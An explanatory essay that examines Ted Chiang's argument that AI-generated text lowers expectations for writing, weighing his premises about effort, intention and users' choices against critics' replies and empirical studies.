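# Does AI-generated text lower expectations for writing?

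## The argument and where it comes from

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, argued that generative AI (programs that produce text or images on request) has been best at "lowering our expectations". In his view, people now expect less of what they read and of themselves when they write for others. Besides art, the essay, which The New Yorker published on 31 August 2024, discusses emails, business reports and student essays. Chiang is best known for the novella "Story of Your Life", the source of the film *Arrival*, and has also worked as a freelance technical writer.

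Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a higher probability to the way each passage actually continues. They then adjust it towards answers that people, or a scoring model, rate highly, a stage known as preference tuning. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot uses this process to continue a script. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) retells an example Chiang gave in 2026. Given a line announcing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, a model writes dialogue for both. If the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines,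 the model writes the chatbot's.

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI figures in The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*. Some people type a short prompt and send off whatever comes back. Others co-write, which can mean taking suggestions as they type, asking for edits, or giving the model raw material to turn into a draft. WIRED's *AI Drafting My Stories?* describes a technology reporter, Alex Heath, who has AI write drafts from his notes, interview transcripts and emails, and a Fortune reporter, Nick Lichtenberg, who relies heavily on AI and produced 600 stories in less than a year. WIRED bars generated text and does not use AI for editing either. Chiang's argument applies less to a person who feeds in ten pages of interview notes than to one who types a single line, because the first has decided more about the result.

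### The five premises

Chiang does not set his argument out in steps. Within days of its publication, the political scientist Henry Farrell summarized it in nine points in *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter. He wrote that Chiang's most important objections do not depend on what counts as art. The part of the argument about expectations can be reconstructed as five premises, though the selection and numbering are not Chiang's.

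1. Writing deserves a reader's attention only if its writer put effort into it.
2. A person who prompts a model makes few of the choices that go into the text.
3. The model fills in the rest with something like an average of other writers' choices, so generated texts are bland and alike.
4. Readers and writers adjust their standards downwards.
5. Cheaper text raises the amount of text that people and institutions demand.

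From these Chiang concludes that generative AI "reduces the amount of intention in the world".

Chiang argues that worthwhile writing always takes effort, though effort does not guarantee that the result is worthwhile. He applies this to business reports as well as personal emails, while acknowledging that people read the two with different kinds of attention. He accepts that some text "simply needs to exist", such as pages that attract advertising views or paperwork that satisfies an office, and he does not blame people for using a model to write it.

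Chiang roughly estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, one per word, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, which leaves 99 per cent of the choices to the model. He calls this an oversimplification and allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition, and Chiang accepts that someone with that degree of control over a program could deserve to be called an artist. His premise concerns ordinary users and the product companies want to sell them, which generates a large output from a small input.

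He describes two ways the model can make up the difference. It can average what other writers have done, which he equates with the "least interesting choices possible", or it can imitate a particular writer on request, which produces a derivative text. Only averaging directly supports the claim that generated texts resemble one another, because a thousand users who each asked for a different imitation would get texts that were unoriginal but quite different.

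The conclusion also needs an assumption beyond the five premises, that a model's choices carry no intention of their own. Someone who thinks that models do have something like intentions could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. Chiang defends the assumption by arguing that language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can let you know that it is happy to see you, he says, while ChatGPT can say the same and mean nothing by it. He returned to the subject in The Atlantic on 3 June 2026, in an essay whose title flatly denies that AI is conscious (discussed in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, 2026).

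"Less intention" is ambiguous too. In an interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang spoke of a "dilution of intention", which suggests a ratio, with the same amount of thought spread over more words. The 2024 sentence is about a total, which falls only if people prompt where they would otherwise have written. At Chiang's rough count of one choice per word, someone who used to write ten 500-word letters a month made about 5,000 choices. With one thirty-word prompt per letter, they would have to send about 167 letters a month to make as many. So the total can fall even while the volume of text grows several times over, provided that people make a habit of prompting instead of writing.

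Prompting would displace much less writing if readers kept refusing text that nobody had thought about, or if writers were still embarrassed to send it. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, that standards fall. Chiang offers no measurement to support it, such as a survey of readers or a comparison of what editors, teachers or employers accepted before and after 2022. The only audience behaviour he reports is evidence against the premise, since viewers objected so strongly to a Google advertisement in which a father has AI write his daughter's fan letter that Google withdrew it. The premise about demand is a forecast. He calls the growth of required text "inevitable" and illustrates it with a bulleted list that one person's model expands into a document and another person's model shrinks back into a list.

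### What it would mean for expectations to fall

Chiang does not say which of two senses of "expectations" he intends. A predictive expectation is what someone thinks a text will be like, and a normative expectation is the standard they hold it to. A commuter can expect the train to be late and still think it should be on time. Either kind of expectation may also change separately for readers and writers, so his sentence covers four claims.

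| | Predictive expectation falls | Normative expectation falls |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | They think the next email or article will probably be duller, or less sincere, than they would once have thought | They accept, praise or reward text that they would once have rejected |
| Writers | They think they will write less well than they once thought they would | They are content to send out text with less of their own thought in it |

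Researchers would measure predictive expectations and standards differently. A survey can ask readers what they expect to find in their inboxes. Standards show up better in what readers do, such as whether they finish an article, pay for it, reply to it or give it a good grade. The two can also move in opposite directions. A reader who meets a lot of generated text correctly expects more of it, and may become a harsher judge as a result. If people in an experiment marked down a text because they suspected a machine wrote it, that would fit a fall in predictive expectations and count against a fall in standards. Chiang's complaint that the technology is dehumanising makes sense mainly for standards, since a gloomy but accurate forecast about email does little harm by itself.

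A standard for writing can apply to the finished text or to the writer's own part in it. Someone using a model may expect a more fluent letter than he could write alone, yet ask less of himself in producing it. Ratings of the letter would then rise while the problem that worries Chiang got worse. He compares a student using ChatGPT to someone who brings a forklift into the weight room and lifts the weights without getting stronger.

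### Older and newer versions of the complaint

Chiang opens with Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953). An engineer who secretly wants to be a writer decides that the rules of English grammar are almost mathematical, and builds a machine that writes a short story in thirty seconds and a novel in fifteen minutes. The operator uses handles and foot pedals to control the humour and pathos. Within a year the machine produces half the fiction published in English. The story anticipates the premise about choices, because the operator makes a few large decisions and leaves all the small ones to the machine. Readers in the story buy the novels gladly, and Chiang fears that real readers would do roughly the same.

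George Orwell made a similar complaint in 1946, in *Politics and the English Language*. He wrote that bad modern prose consists of "gumming together long strips of words" that someone else has already put in order. He thought people write this way because it is easy, and that the ready-made phrases replace part of their thinking. In his view, a political speaker who talks this way has gone some distance towards turning himself into a machine. He also thought that bad habits spread by imitation, which is close to the idea that standards adjust to whatever is around. But he believed the damage could be reversed, and gave the example of two clichés that had disappeared after a few journalists jeered at them.

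Orwell both supports Chiang's argument and complicates it. If so much prose was already ready-made in 1946, then finding bland prose in 2026 proves little about AI without a comparison to what people wrote before chatbots. Orwell also took a stale phrase as a sign that the writer was not thinking, whereas Chiang does not object to stale phrases in themselves, since an apology as worn as "I'm sorry" is still worth having if the speaker means it.

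Several of the 2024 premises appear in an earlier form in Chiang (2023), *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The essay opens with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three. To save space, the copier stored similar-looking patches of the image only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same patch. Engineers call this lossy compression because it permanently discards information. Chiang proposed that a language model does the same to the text of the Web, keeping the gist and rebuilding the wording, and that its factual errors are perfectly legible, like the wrong room sizes. In his account, the model interpolates, like a program that fills in a missing pixel from its neighbours, an idea that anticipates his later claim about averages. He also argued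 that the hours a writer spends on unoriginal work make original work possible later.

Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, objects that Chiang's analogy picks the wrong kind of compression. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generation puts randomness back. If a model draws a fresh sample each time, it does not have to return one average text, so the charge of sameness depends on how much its samples vary, which can be measured. Chiang said his analogy would no longer apply if models wrote well enough for developers to train new models on the results, which he thought would take a major breakthrough. Developers now routinely train models on such text, so by his own test the analogy no longer holds, though his remarks about what writers learn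 from drafting do not depend on it.

*Large Language Muddle* (2025), an editorial in the literary magazine n+1 that Truthdig also ran, makes the same complaint more angrily. The magazine's editors ask their colleagues to learn to recognise machine prose, refuse to publish it, and make its use shameful. They mention overworked professors who give up on assessing a flood of ChatGPT essays and hand everyone an A-minus. This is the kind of fall in readers' standards that Chiang describes, though the evidence is anecdotal. The editors themselves are trying to raise standards because they expect text to get worse.

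John Warner, a columnist who has written several books on the teaching of writing, comes closest to Chiang's conclusion. In *More Than Words*, quoted by Hirsh (2025), he writes that "writing is communicating with intention." In his view, language models do not write and only "generate syntax". But he thinks part of the decline came before chatbots. According to *Against the Bullshit Machines*, The Bulwark's review of the book, he argues that schools were already spending too much of their writing time on exercises not worth preserving. If he is right, low expectations helped make room for chatbots, and anyone who blames chatbots for low expectations has to show that expectations fell further after chatbots arrived.

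*Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students* (2026), from Columbia's Asian American Initiative, reports that Chiang was still making his argument in the spring of 2026, contrasting the many decisions an artist makes with the large outputs AI produces from small inputs. Progress in AI has made one claim in his 2024 essay out of date, that nobody could write a program able to learn even a simple task in twenty-four tries without prior information about it. He also predicted that programs able to do whatever a human can do would not arrive in the next few years, and that period has not yet ended.

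The five premises do not depend on those remarks. Better models do not change whether a writer's effort matters to a reader, or how much of a text a short prompt determines. The charge of blandness is the most likely to weaken as models improve, but a more capable model could still give a million users the same excellent answer. Better models may strengthen the claims about standards and demand, because people hand over more of their writing to a program that does it well.

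## Does writing worth reading need a writer's effort?

Chiang's first premise makes effort necessary, but not sufficient, for writing to deserve a reader's attention. A counterexample would therefore be a text that deserves reading but took its writer no effort, not a dull report that took a month to write.

How hard it is to find such a text depends on what "effort" means, and Chiang's wording shifts. Two sentences after stating the premise, he writes that an email or a report deserves a reader's attention only if the writer "put some thought into it", which is a much weaker requirement. A manager who considers for ten seconds whether a two-line email might alarm her staff has put some thought into it, but few people would say she had made an effort.

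### What "effort" can mean

A writer's effort can mean the time spent, the difficulty of the work, the thought that goes into it, or what the writer stands to lose, such as a good reputation if the text turns out to be false. These often go together, but not always. A slow typist spends more time on the same letter than a fast one. A beginner finds a sonnet harder to write than a master does, and usually writes a worse one. A whistleblower can type one sentence in a minute and lose her job over it.

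Chiang draws on more than one of these meanings. In an interview for Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said that writing an essay is useful because it is hard. That difficulty helps the student but doesn't directly benefit the reader. When he discusses readers, the effort he has in mind seems to be thought. In his 2024 essay, he says that art doesn't have to involve tedium but does require "choices at every scale", which a skilled person might make quickly. Time fits his argument worst, although psychologists have usually varied time in their experiments.

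### Four hard cases

Two days after Chiang's essay came out, Henry Oliver objected to the premise that writing worth reading needs a writer's effort. "We just don't know if this is true," he wrote in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (Oliver, 2024), pointing out that some pages come without conscious effort while others take labour. He had in mind cases like a poet with thirty years of practice who writes a good poem in five minutes. He accepts that good writers have to practise a lot.

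A defender of Chiang can use that concession to count the thirty years as part of the poem's effort. But the same poet could type a one-line prompt and publish the result unread, and the thirty years would count towards that poem too. Practice counts only if the poet applies it to the particular words of the poem, by recognising a good line and keeping it or a weak one and cutting it. That is thought, and it can be very fast. The five-minute poem therefore refutes the premise if effort means time or felt strain, but not if it means thought.

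In a reply to a comment on his newsletter, The Common Reader, Oliver called the premise an empirical question that nobody can answer. Part of it is empirical, since researchers could ask writers how hard they worked on their best pages, or record their drafts. But whether a page deserves attention is a value judgement, which those records can't settle. Chiang also has to avoid assuming that every admired page took hidden effort, because that would make the premise true by definition.

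A dictated memoir can be worth reading even if its author never writes a sentence. Suppose a retired nurse enjoys talking into a recorder for twenty hours, and an editor turns the recordings into a book. Readers want the book because she was on the ward and decided what to tell. Her thought matters, and so does her responsibility for the truth of the story. If the editor invented a death to improve a chapter, a year of careful editing would not make up for it.

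Responsibility matters even more in a ghostwritten speech, which the speechwriter works on for a week and the minister reads through once. The speech satisfies Chiang's premise, taken literally, because the person who wrote it made an effort. But voters listen because the minister commits the government to what she reads out. A promise to shorten hospital waiting lists would deserve just as much attention if the speechwriter had written it in ten minutes. In the interview with Erickson, Chiang imagined a person who types a plot into a kiosk and receives the closest matching book from a library, with the proper names changed. He denies that this person is the book's author. By that reasoning, the minister who ordered a speech is not its author either, but she is still bound by it.

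The hardest case for Chiang is a useful manual. A model generates instructions for replacing a boiler valve, and a heating engineer tries every step, corrects two of them and signs the result. Nobody laboured over the sentences, but the engineer's checking gives a householder a reason to trust them, and Chiang could count the checking as thought. If a model's manuals had proved right thousands of times, however, a householder could sensibly rely on an unchecked one, as people rely on a calculator. When people read a text only for correct information, a reliable source can replace both the writer's thought and anyone's responsibility for the text.

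These cases don't refute a narrower premise, that when readers take a text as something a person is telling them, someone should have thought about it and should take responsibility for it. This premise is more plausible than Chiang's, but it excludes much less. It rules out forwarding an unread draft, but it may allow someone to prompt a model, read the result closely and take responsibility for it. To object to that second practice, Chiang has to rely on his premise about choices and argue that checking a text involves too few decisions of one's own.

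### Does the premise rank art by labour?

In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, published in The Atlantic five days after Chiang's essay, Matteo Wong (2024) accused Chiang of judging art by the amount of work in it. His counterexamples include a Dada artist who dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed, Salvador Dalí, who fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar, who used simple algorithms to place lines and shapes. The French art establishment once ridiculed Manet and Monet partly because their canvases needed less effort than academic realism, so a critic who ranked paintings by labour would have undervalued them.

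However, Chiang's premise sets only a minimum of effort. It doesn't imply that a painting that took a year is better than one that took a morning. Wong also concedes that in all his examples people gave time and attention to conceiving the work. Those examples therefore meet a requirement that artists put thought into their work. Wong adds that artists who use AI might give the same time and attention, as Chiang had already allowed in the case of Bennett Miller.

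People still disagree about which part of making a work needs thought. Chiang holds that the small choices made while carrying out a work matter as much as the large ones made in conceiving it. The collage of dropped paper is a problem for him, since gravity made the small choices. In the interview with Erickson, he gave a partial answer using the novelist Philip K. Dick, who plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination. Dick still had to write the book, and the coins did not help him write it any faster. This explains why chance is harmless when it prompts a person who then does the writing. It does not explain the collage, because chance produced the finished arrangement. Chiang could say that the collage rests on one good idea, and that a thousand more made the same way would add little.

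Wong also worries about jobs. He argues that if a report deserves attention only when its writer put thought into it, people might conclude that rote work is worthless and that an employer may reasonably hand it to a machine. This confuses whether a text deserves to be read with whether a worker deserves a livelihood. A clerk who fills in forms that nobody reads still needs the wage. Wong is right, though, that a report written in a hurry is not worthless, and requiring "some thought" allows for that better than requiring "effort" does.

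### The machine with a button

In the 2025 interview, Chiang asked people who love paintings to imagine a machine that produces a profoundly moving image every time they press a button. He thinks they could not respond with rapture to every image. Knowing that the machine made each one at a touch, and could keep making more without end, would lead them to treat its output as disposable. Museum visitors, by contrast, know that they are looking at an exceptional selection of what people have made.

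He expects AI enthusiasts to call this a prejudice, since no measurement would distinguish the machine's images from the museum's. He concludes instead that the value of art is "not solely inherent to the object". Part of it comes from knowing how the work was made, and part from the viewer's own life.

Chiang's machine differs from the museum in several ways at once, because it makes images without effort and without limit, and no person means anything by them. His stated reason mostly concerns the endless supply. If the machine broke after making one image, nobody could press the button for another, so that image would no longer be disposable in his sense, though it took no more effort to make. If a human painter finished a masterpiece every minute, her admirers might tire of her work too. So the example better supports the idea that abundance lowers value than the idea that value requires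 effort.

His conclusion about origins is more convincing when a work is presented as having a particular origin. Suppose a woman treasures a letter from her late grandfather, then learns that a neighbour forged it. The letter loses most of its worth to her even though every word is the same, and few people would call her reaction prejudice. Learning that a boiler manual was forged would matter only if it cast doubt on the instructions.

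The thought experiment also raises a problem for Chiang's claim that standards fall. If it is right, people who know how easily an image was made will refuse to value it as they value a painting, so that standard would hold. Expectations could still fall if people did not know, or stopped caring, how the things they read were produced.

### Effort as a cue to quality

*The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments on whether information about effort changes people's judgements. In the first, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In the second, participants saw two abstract paintings, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26, with the figures swapped for half of the group. People tended to prefer whichever painting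 they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. The third used a piece of medieval armour said to have taken 15 or 110 hours. The hours influenced ratings more when the picture of the armour was blurry.

The poem result, the only one about writing, held up less well than the painting result when other researchers retested both. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, reproduced the result for paintings but not for the poem. A revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results. Two experiments in *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) suggest that people have no fixed rule about effort. Participants drew different conclusions from effort depending on whether the researchers had exposed them to the idea that good art takes effort or that it takes talent.

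In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people in the United States a short description of someone writing with AI and asked whether the writer needed to disclose it. The descriptions varied separately in how much effort the writer made, for example by spending a long time refining prompts, and in how deliberately the writer steered the model towards a plan. Stated effort made no significant difference, but deliberate steering cut the odds of calling disclosure necessary by about 71 per cent among participants who took the reader's perspective. This fits the idea that readers care more about thought than effort. But participants judged the need for disclosure, not the worth of the text, and the margin of error is wide enough that effort could have a moderate effect in either direction.

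Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, asked readers to guess how long a story had taken to write. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and showed each reader one of them, naming a human author, Claude, or no author. Among the 254 readers analysed, the typical guess was 148 minutes for the supposed human and 6 minutes for the AI. The stories' ratings were 4.72 and 4.52 out of 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to detect a slight penalty for AI authorship, and experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* did find that readers enjoyed stories less when they believed AI was involved. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who guessed a longer writing time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it came from an AI. Imagining more work may have increased their enjoyment,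 or enjoying the story may have led them to imagine more work.

Other studies asked people about hypothetical or remembered work. In seven studies by Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019), 1,463 participants judged how to divide a product's ownership and proceeds between the person who had the idea and the person who made it. They favoured the maker, largely because they thought the maker had worked harder. This matches Chiang's remark about strangers who offer novelists an idea in return for half the proceeds. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 70 people, mostly students, in which 73 per cent said they would pay more for human-made work. This is weak evidence because nobody had to pay.

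Effort may not be what makers value most. According to *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt their AI-assisted works were less authentic than the ones they made alone, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for perceived effort. A sense that the work carried its maker's love accounted for over half of the gap.

These experiments can show that readers care about effort, but not that they should. People might use effort to guess at quality when it is hard to see, which would explain why hours of work mattered more for the blurry image of armour. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* notes that effort is usually a fair guide, because a book that took long to write and revise tends to be better. If readers prefer laboured work only for this reason, they would not need to consider effort when they could judge the text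 directly. Chiang's argument requires readers to value a writer's thought even when they can see how good the text is. To test that, an experimenter would have to give people full information about the text's quality and vary what they know about the writer.

The shortcut also works badly for generated text, because its polish is little indication of how hard anyone worked on it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants judged that the AI's replies showed more effort than human ones.

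## How much of a generated text does its user choose?

Chiang's second premise is that a person who prompts a model makes few of the choices in the resulting text. At one choice per word, a hundred-word prompt accounts for one per cent of the choices in a ten-thousand-word story. Chiang counts unconscious choices as well as deliberate ones.

### The count in bits

Writers choose some words more freely than others. After "once upon a", the word "time" is hardly a choice. Information theory accounts for this by measuring, in bits, how hard a text is to predict. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, because a reader who has seen the preceding text can guess much of what follows. If a word has five letters on average, Chiang's story holds about 50,000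 bits and the prompt about 500, or one per cent as many.

The result has to match Chiang's because the calculation applies the same rate to the story and the prompt. The user doesn't choose the other 49,500 bits. Some come from the model's learned defaults, the probabilities that make certain words and plots likely when the prompt leaves them open, and the rest come from random sampling.

Generated prose is easier to predict than human prose, so the prompt's true share is probably a little higher. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, put fluent model-written text at about 1.4 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate the story would contain about 19,000 bits, and the prompt would supply between 2 and 3 per cent of them.

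The computer scientist Clayton Ramsey, quoted in hidde.blog's *The human input is more interesting*, would rather read the prompt than the output, which he says "has less substance than the prompt". He is right if the reader wants to know what the user had to say, since the model can only guess at what the user meant but left out. But his claim is wrong for a text like the boiler manual, where a one-line request can produce pages of useful detail that the user never knew.

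### Measuring a person's share

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) turned the information count into a score in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They calculate how surprising a text is to a model with and without the user's prompt. The score is the percentage by which the prompt reduces the surprise, so a text whose surprise falls from 100 units to 40 counts as 60 per cent human. They also asked people which of two texts owed more to its human user, and the answers agreed with the score for about 96 per cent of pairs.

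However, the percentages are hard to take literally. When Amin and colleagues had a model write 30 news articles from different kinds of input, articles polished from a complete human draft averaged 85 per cent, those written from the key ideas 71 per cent, those from a headline 54 per cent and those from only a subject 49 per cent. Someone who types only a subject has not decided half the article. The score is high because its baseline is a model that knows nothing about the task, so naming the topic is enough to raise it a lot.

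Amin and colleagues also found the score easy to inflate. When they added eight meaningless codes to the headline prompt and told the model to copy them into the article, the score rose by 20 points, passing that of articles written from the key ideas.

In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) use a stricter baseline, the article a model writes from the headline alone. They list the facts in an article, have the model rebuild it from fewer and fewer of them, and record how much they must remove before the rebuilt version is no more surprising than the baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.7 for human-written news articles and 0 for articles generated from a headline. This supports Chiang's premise for the shortest prompts. But the method is imperfect, because articles by a different model looked somewhat original even though no person had added anything.

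### Dilution of intention

By 2025 Chiang was putting less weight on the count. In the interview with Erickson, he called art "a concentrated form of intention" and said that generative AI dilutes it by turning small inputs into big outputs. He explained the problem in terms of controls. A pilot's yoke has to move in more ways than a steering wheel because a plane can move in more ways than a car. Photoshop suits image-making because it has many controls whose effects an experienced user can predict. A short prompt offers few ways to adjust the result, and its effects are hard to predict.

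He told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that a writer's medium is sentences, and that he cannot picture a technology that would give writers more control over them than they already have. A user can get exactly the sentence she wants by typing it, but then she is writing it herself.

Chiang uses an imagined kiosk, where a librarian finds the book closest to a customer's plot and changes the names, to argue about who deserves credit for generated text. He says the customer would be a plagiarist even if every book in the library were out of copyright, and even if she didn't know how the kiosk worked. He argues that having an idea for a book doesn't make her its author, just as having an idea for a flying car doesn't make her its inventor. He admits that a model's output may be further from any original, but thinks this doesn't change the ethics.

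A customer's request at the kiosk can determine a text without the customer choosing what is in it. A thirteen-digit book number picks out one novel, but nobody credits the buyer with its sentences. The example shows that the customer did not write the novel. It does not show that the novel has less intention in it, because the novel is full of its original author's intentions.

Chiang accepts Philip K. Dick's use of the I Ching because the coins prompted Dick to write, whereas a chatbot user prompts a machine to write. The coins could not have helped someone who had never written before to produce a novel. Chiang would accept using a model as a source of ideas in the same way, though he thinks a tarot deck is a cheaper way to get them. Dick gave up some of the large decisions about plot but wrote the sentences himself, while a person who prompts a novel makes large decisions about plot and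 leaves the sentences to the model. Accepting Dick's method and rejecting the prompter's therefore makes sense only if the sentences matter a great deal.

Chiang's last comparison, which he credits to the philosopher Tobias Rees, is with the electric guitar. It made new kinds of music possible, though it did not let musicians play faster or spare beginners years of practice. Chiang thinks a software equivalent might use machine learning, but not generative AI, which he defines by its small inputs and large outputs.

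### From one line to a finished draft

People use the same chatbot in very different ways, and the user's share of the choices varies accordingly.

| What the person does | What the person decides | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Types one line and sends the result | The subject and the kind of text | Almost all the content and wording |
| Supplies a detailed outline | The argument or plot, and its order | The wording and most of the detail |
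| Rejects and revises many versions | Which versions survive and what to change next | What each new version contains |
| Has an agent draft from her own notes | The facts and claims | The wording, the emphasis and the links between points |
| Sends a finished draft for grammar correction | The content and nearly all the wording | The corrections |

Oliver objected that Chiang's count leaves out revision, since a user can prompt repeatedly and get very different results. In the best-known case, Bennett Miller wrote detailed prompts and repeatedly told DALL-E 2 how to alter its images, as well as sifting through the hundred thousand it generated for him.

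Selecting among generated versions gives a user some control, but less than the number of rejected versions suggests. Miller kept about one image in five thousand. That choice supplies about twelve bits of information, because halving five thousand twelve times leaves roughly one. At Shannon's rate, a prompt of two or three words carries as much. So most of Miller's control probably came from the changes he asked for after looking at each image, not from selecting among them.

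The user's contribution also depends on the size of the pieces she chooses between. Someone who asks for ten complete stories and keeps the best supplies only about three bits. If she picks from ten versions of each sentence in a 600-sentence story, she supplies about 2,000 bits, four times as much as the hundred-word prompt. That is still a small part of the story's information, but she has made a decision about every sentence, as Chiang asks of a writer.

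*NIRVANA* (2026) collected essays that students wrote with ChatGPT and first measured each student's contribution as the proportion of words in the final essay that the student had typed. But a student who wrote a whole essay alone and then replaced it with ChatGPT's corrected version would score near zero. The paper therefore added a second measure, the student's share of all additions and deletions. This measure credits students for deleting ChatGPT's text because deciding what to cut takes judgement.

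The user's ideas are most clearly separate from the model's words when the model drafts from the user's notes. Sharma and colleagues imagine a scientist reviewing a paper for a journal. She finds that a proof fails in one case and that a comparison is unfair, then has a model expand her notes into a full review. Although the model wrote most of the review, she did the work of judging the paper, which is what the journal needed from her.

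These cases suggest that there is no fixed percentage of a text that its user must choose. A better test comes from Chiang's doubt that anyone could replace every sentence in a thriller with another of the same meaning and leave the book as entertaining. If such a swap would spoil a text, someone who left its sentences to a model gave up choices that matter. If it would make little difference, as with the scientist's review, supplying the content is enough. By this test, an outline may be enough for a business report but not for a novel, and a user who writes a draft and has the model correct only its grammar passes easily.

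Chiang would probably find this too lenient. He told Erickson that even a professor writing a philosophy paper needs to have thought about every sentence to feel that the work is good. One reason, according to Ben Roy, quoted in Elezea's *No One Else Can Speak the Words on Your Lips* (2026), is that writers often do not know what they think until they have worked through their half-formed ideas, so a prompt cannot contain the choices they would have made along the way. This applies strongly to an exploratory essay, but less to a review whose author found the errors before she wrote anything.

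Another difficulty is that a model may have written a user's notes too. Amin and colleagues describe two people with identical prompts and identical final documents, one of whom worked out the claims herself while the other pasted them in from an earlier chat. No scoring method could tell the two apart from the prompt and the document alone, so evidence of how much a person chose has to include drafts or other records of the process.

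### Can a few choices be enough?

The writer and curator Jesse Damiani points out in *What Ted Chiang’s New Yorker Essay Gets Wrong About Art and AI* that science, cooking and basketball also involve many choices, so choices alone cannot define art. He adds that Marcel Duchamp turned ordinary objects, including a urinal, into art by choosing them. The Duchamp example is a good objection to a rule that art needs thousands of choices, but it is a weaker defense of someone who prompts a novel, because Duchamp took credit for choosing the urinal, not for making it.

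In *Writing with AI*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) defends prompting by describing AI as a medium, like painting or photography. He argues that a photographer makes far fewer decisions than a painter and can still make art. He adds that a prompt can draw on a lifetime of reading and thinking, so it can reflect more choices than its length suggests. Bob Dylan claimed to have written "Blowin' in the Wind" in ten minutes, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years.

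But experience, like the practised poet's thirty years, shapes a text only where the person applies it. Dylan could apply his to every line of the song, while a prompter can apply hers only to what she types and which results she accepts. Chiang had already answered the comparison with photography, arguing that cameras turned out to offer a vast number of choices and image generators do not. O'Reilly replies that people discover a medium's choices gradually. The first films were recorded stage plays, and he thinks writing with AI is at about the same point.

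He also objects that Chiang's argument is "one you can always win as long as you control the givens". This is partly fair, because if generative AI is defined as turning small inputs into large outputs, anyone who puts in a lot becomes an exception. Chiang grants that a person who typed a hundred thousand words of prompts to get a novel might deserve to be called its author, though he doubts that companies want to sell such a program.

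There is some evidence for the remaining claim, which is about how most people use chatbots. Xie and colleagues sampled 2,000 requests for writing help or creative writing and 500 requests for editing from a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, in proportion to how common each type was. The editing requests generally got higher human-contribution scores. In the two examples they describe, an editing request scored 93 per cent and a creative one 16 per cent.

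O'Reilly's account of how he uses AI supports Chiang more than O'Reilly intends. For this essay he wrote a 300-word prompt, got back a 660-word draft that mostly tidied his own words, and rewrote it into about 3,000 words. He estimates that 40 or 50 of those words, under 2 per cent, came from Claude, and says he probably spent longer than he would have without it. Chiang could accept all of this, since O'Reilly used the model for research and to get himself writing. When ChatGPT summarised a meeting for O'Reilly's colleagues, O'Reilly was happy to call the program the author.

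O'Reilly's earlier essay, "Why AI Needs Us", is a harder case. It came out of an hours-long conversation, and he says he is its author although Claude wrote every word, including turns of phrase he would never have used. His role sounds closer to that of an interviewer, who can draw out an excellent answer without choosing its sentences.

Chiang told O'Reilly by email that not everything a person writes needs to reflect their deepest thinking, but that their best work probably will. He doubts that AI can increase the quantity of writing without lowering its quality, and he considers it a separate claim that AI could raise quality. O'Reilly thinks good writers may yet do better work with it. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, took a middle position in a 2026 post also called *Writing with AI*. He suggested that writing with AI may well be a medium, but that its product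 differs from the writing it replaces, as a photograph differs from a painting.

In another reply, *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel doubts that human writers choose as much as Chiang supposes. He notes that other people had already used Dahl's writing machine to introduce generative AI, and that his own 2022 essay had made much the same argument as Chiang's. He describes some of a writer's choices as "almost like an autocomplete". He loosely estimates that the average essay is 99.9 per cent unoriginal, and that a good writer like Chiang might get that down to 90. Hoel finds this reassuring, because he thinks the small original part is the hardest for AI to match.

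Chiang had already answered that most of what people say is unoriginal and that this doesn't matter. In his view, a work is new because a particular person, drawing on their own life, is saying it to someone at a particular moment. In 2025 he added that a person who reads some library books and then writes a derivative, clichéd novel is still its author. So his count of choices depends on who makes them, not on how original they are.

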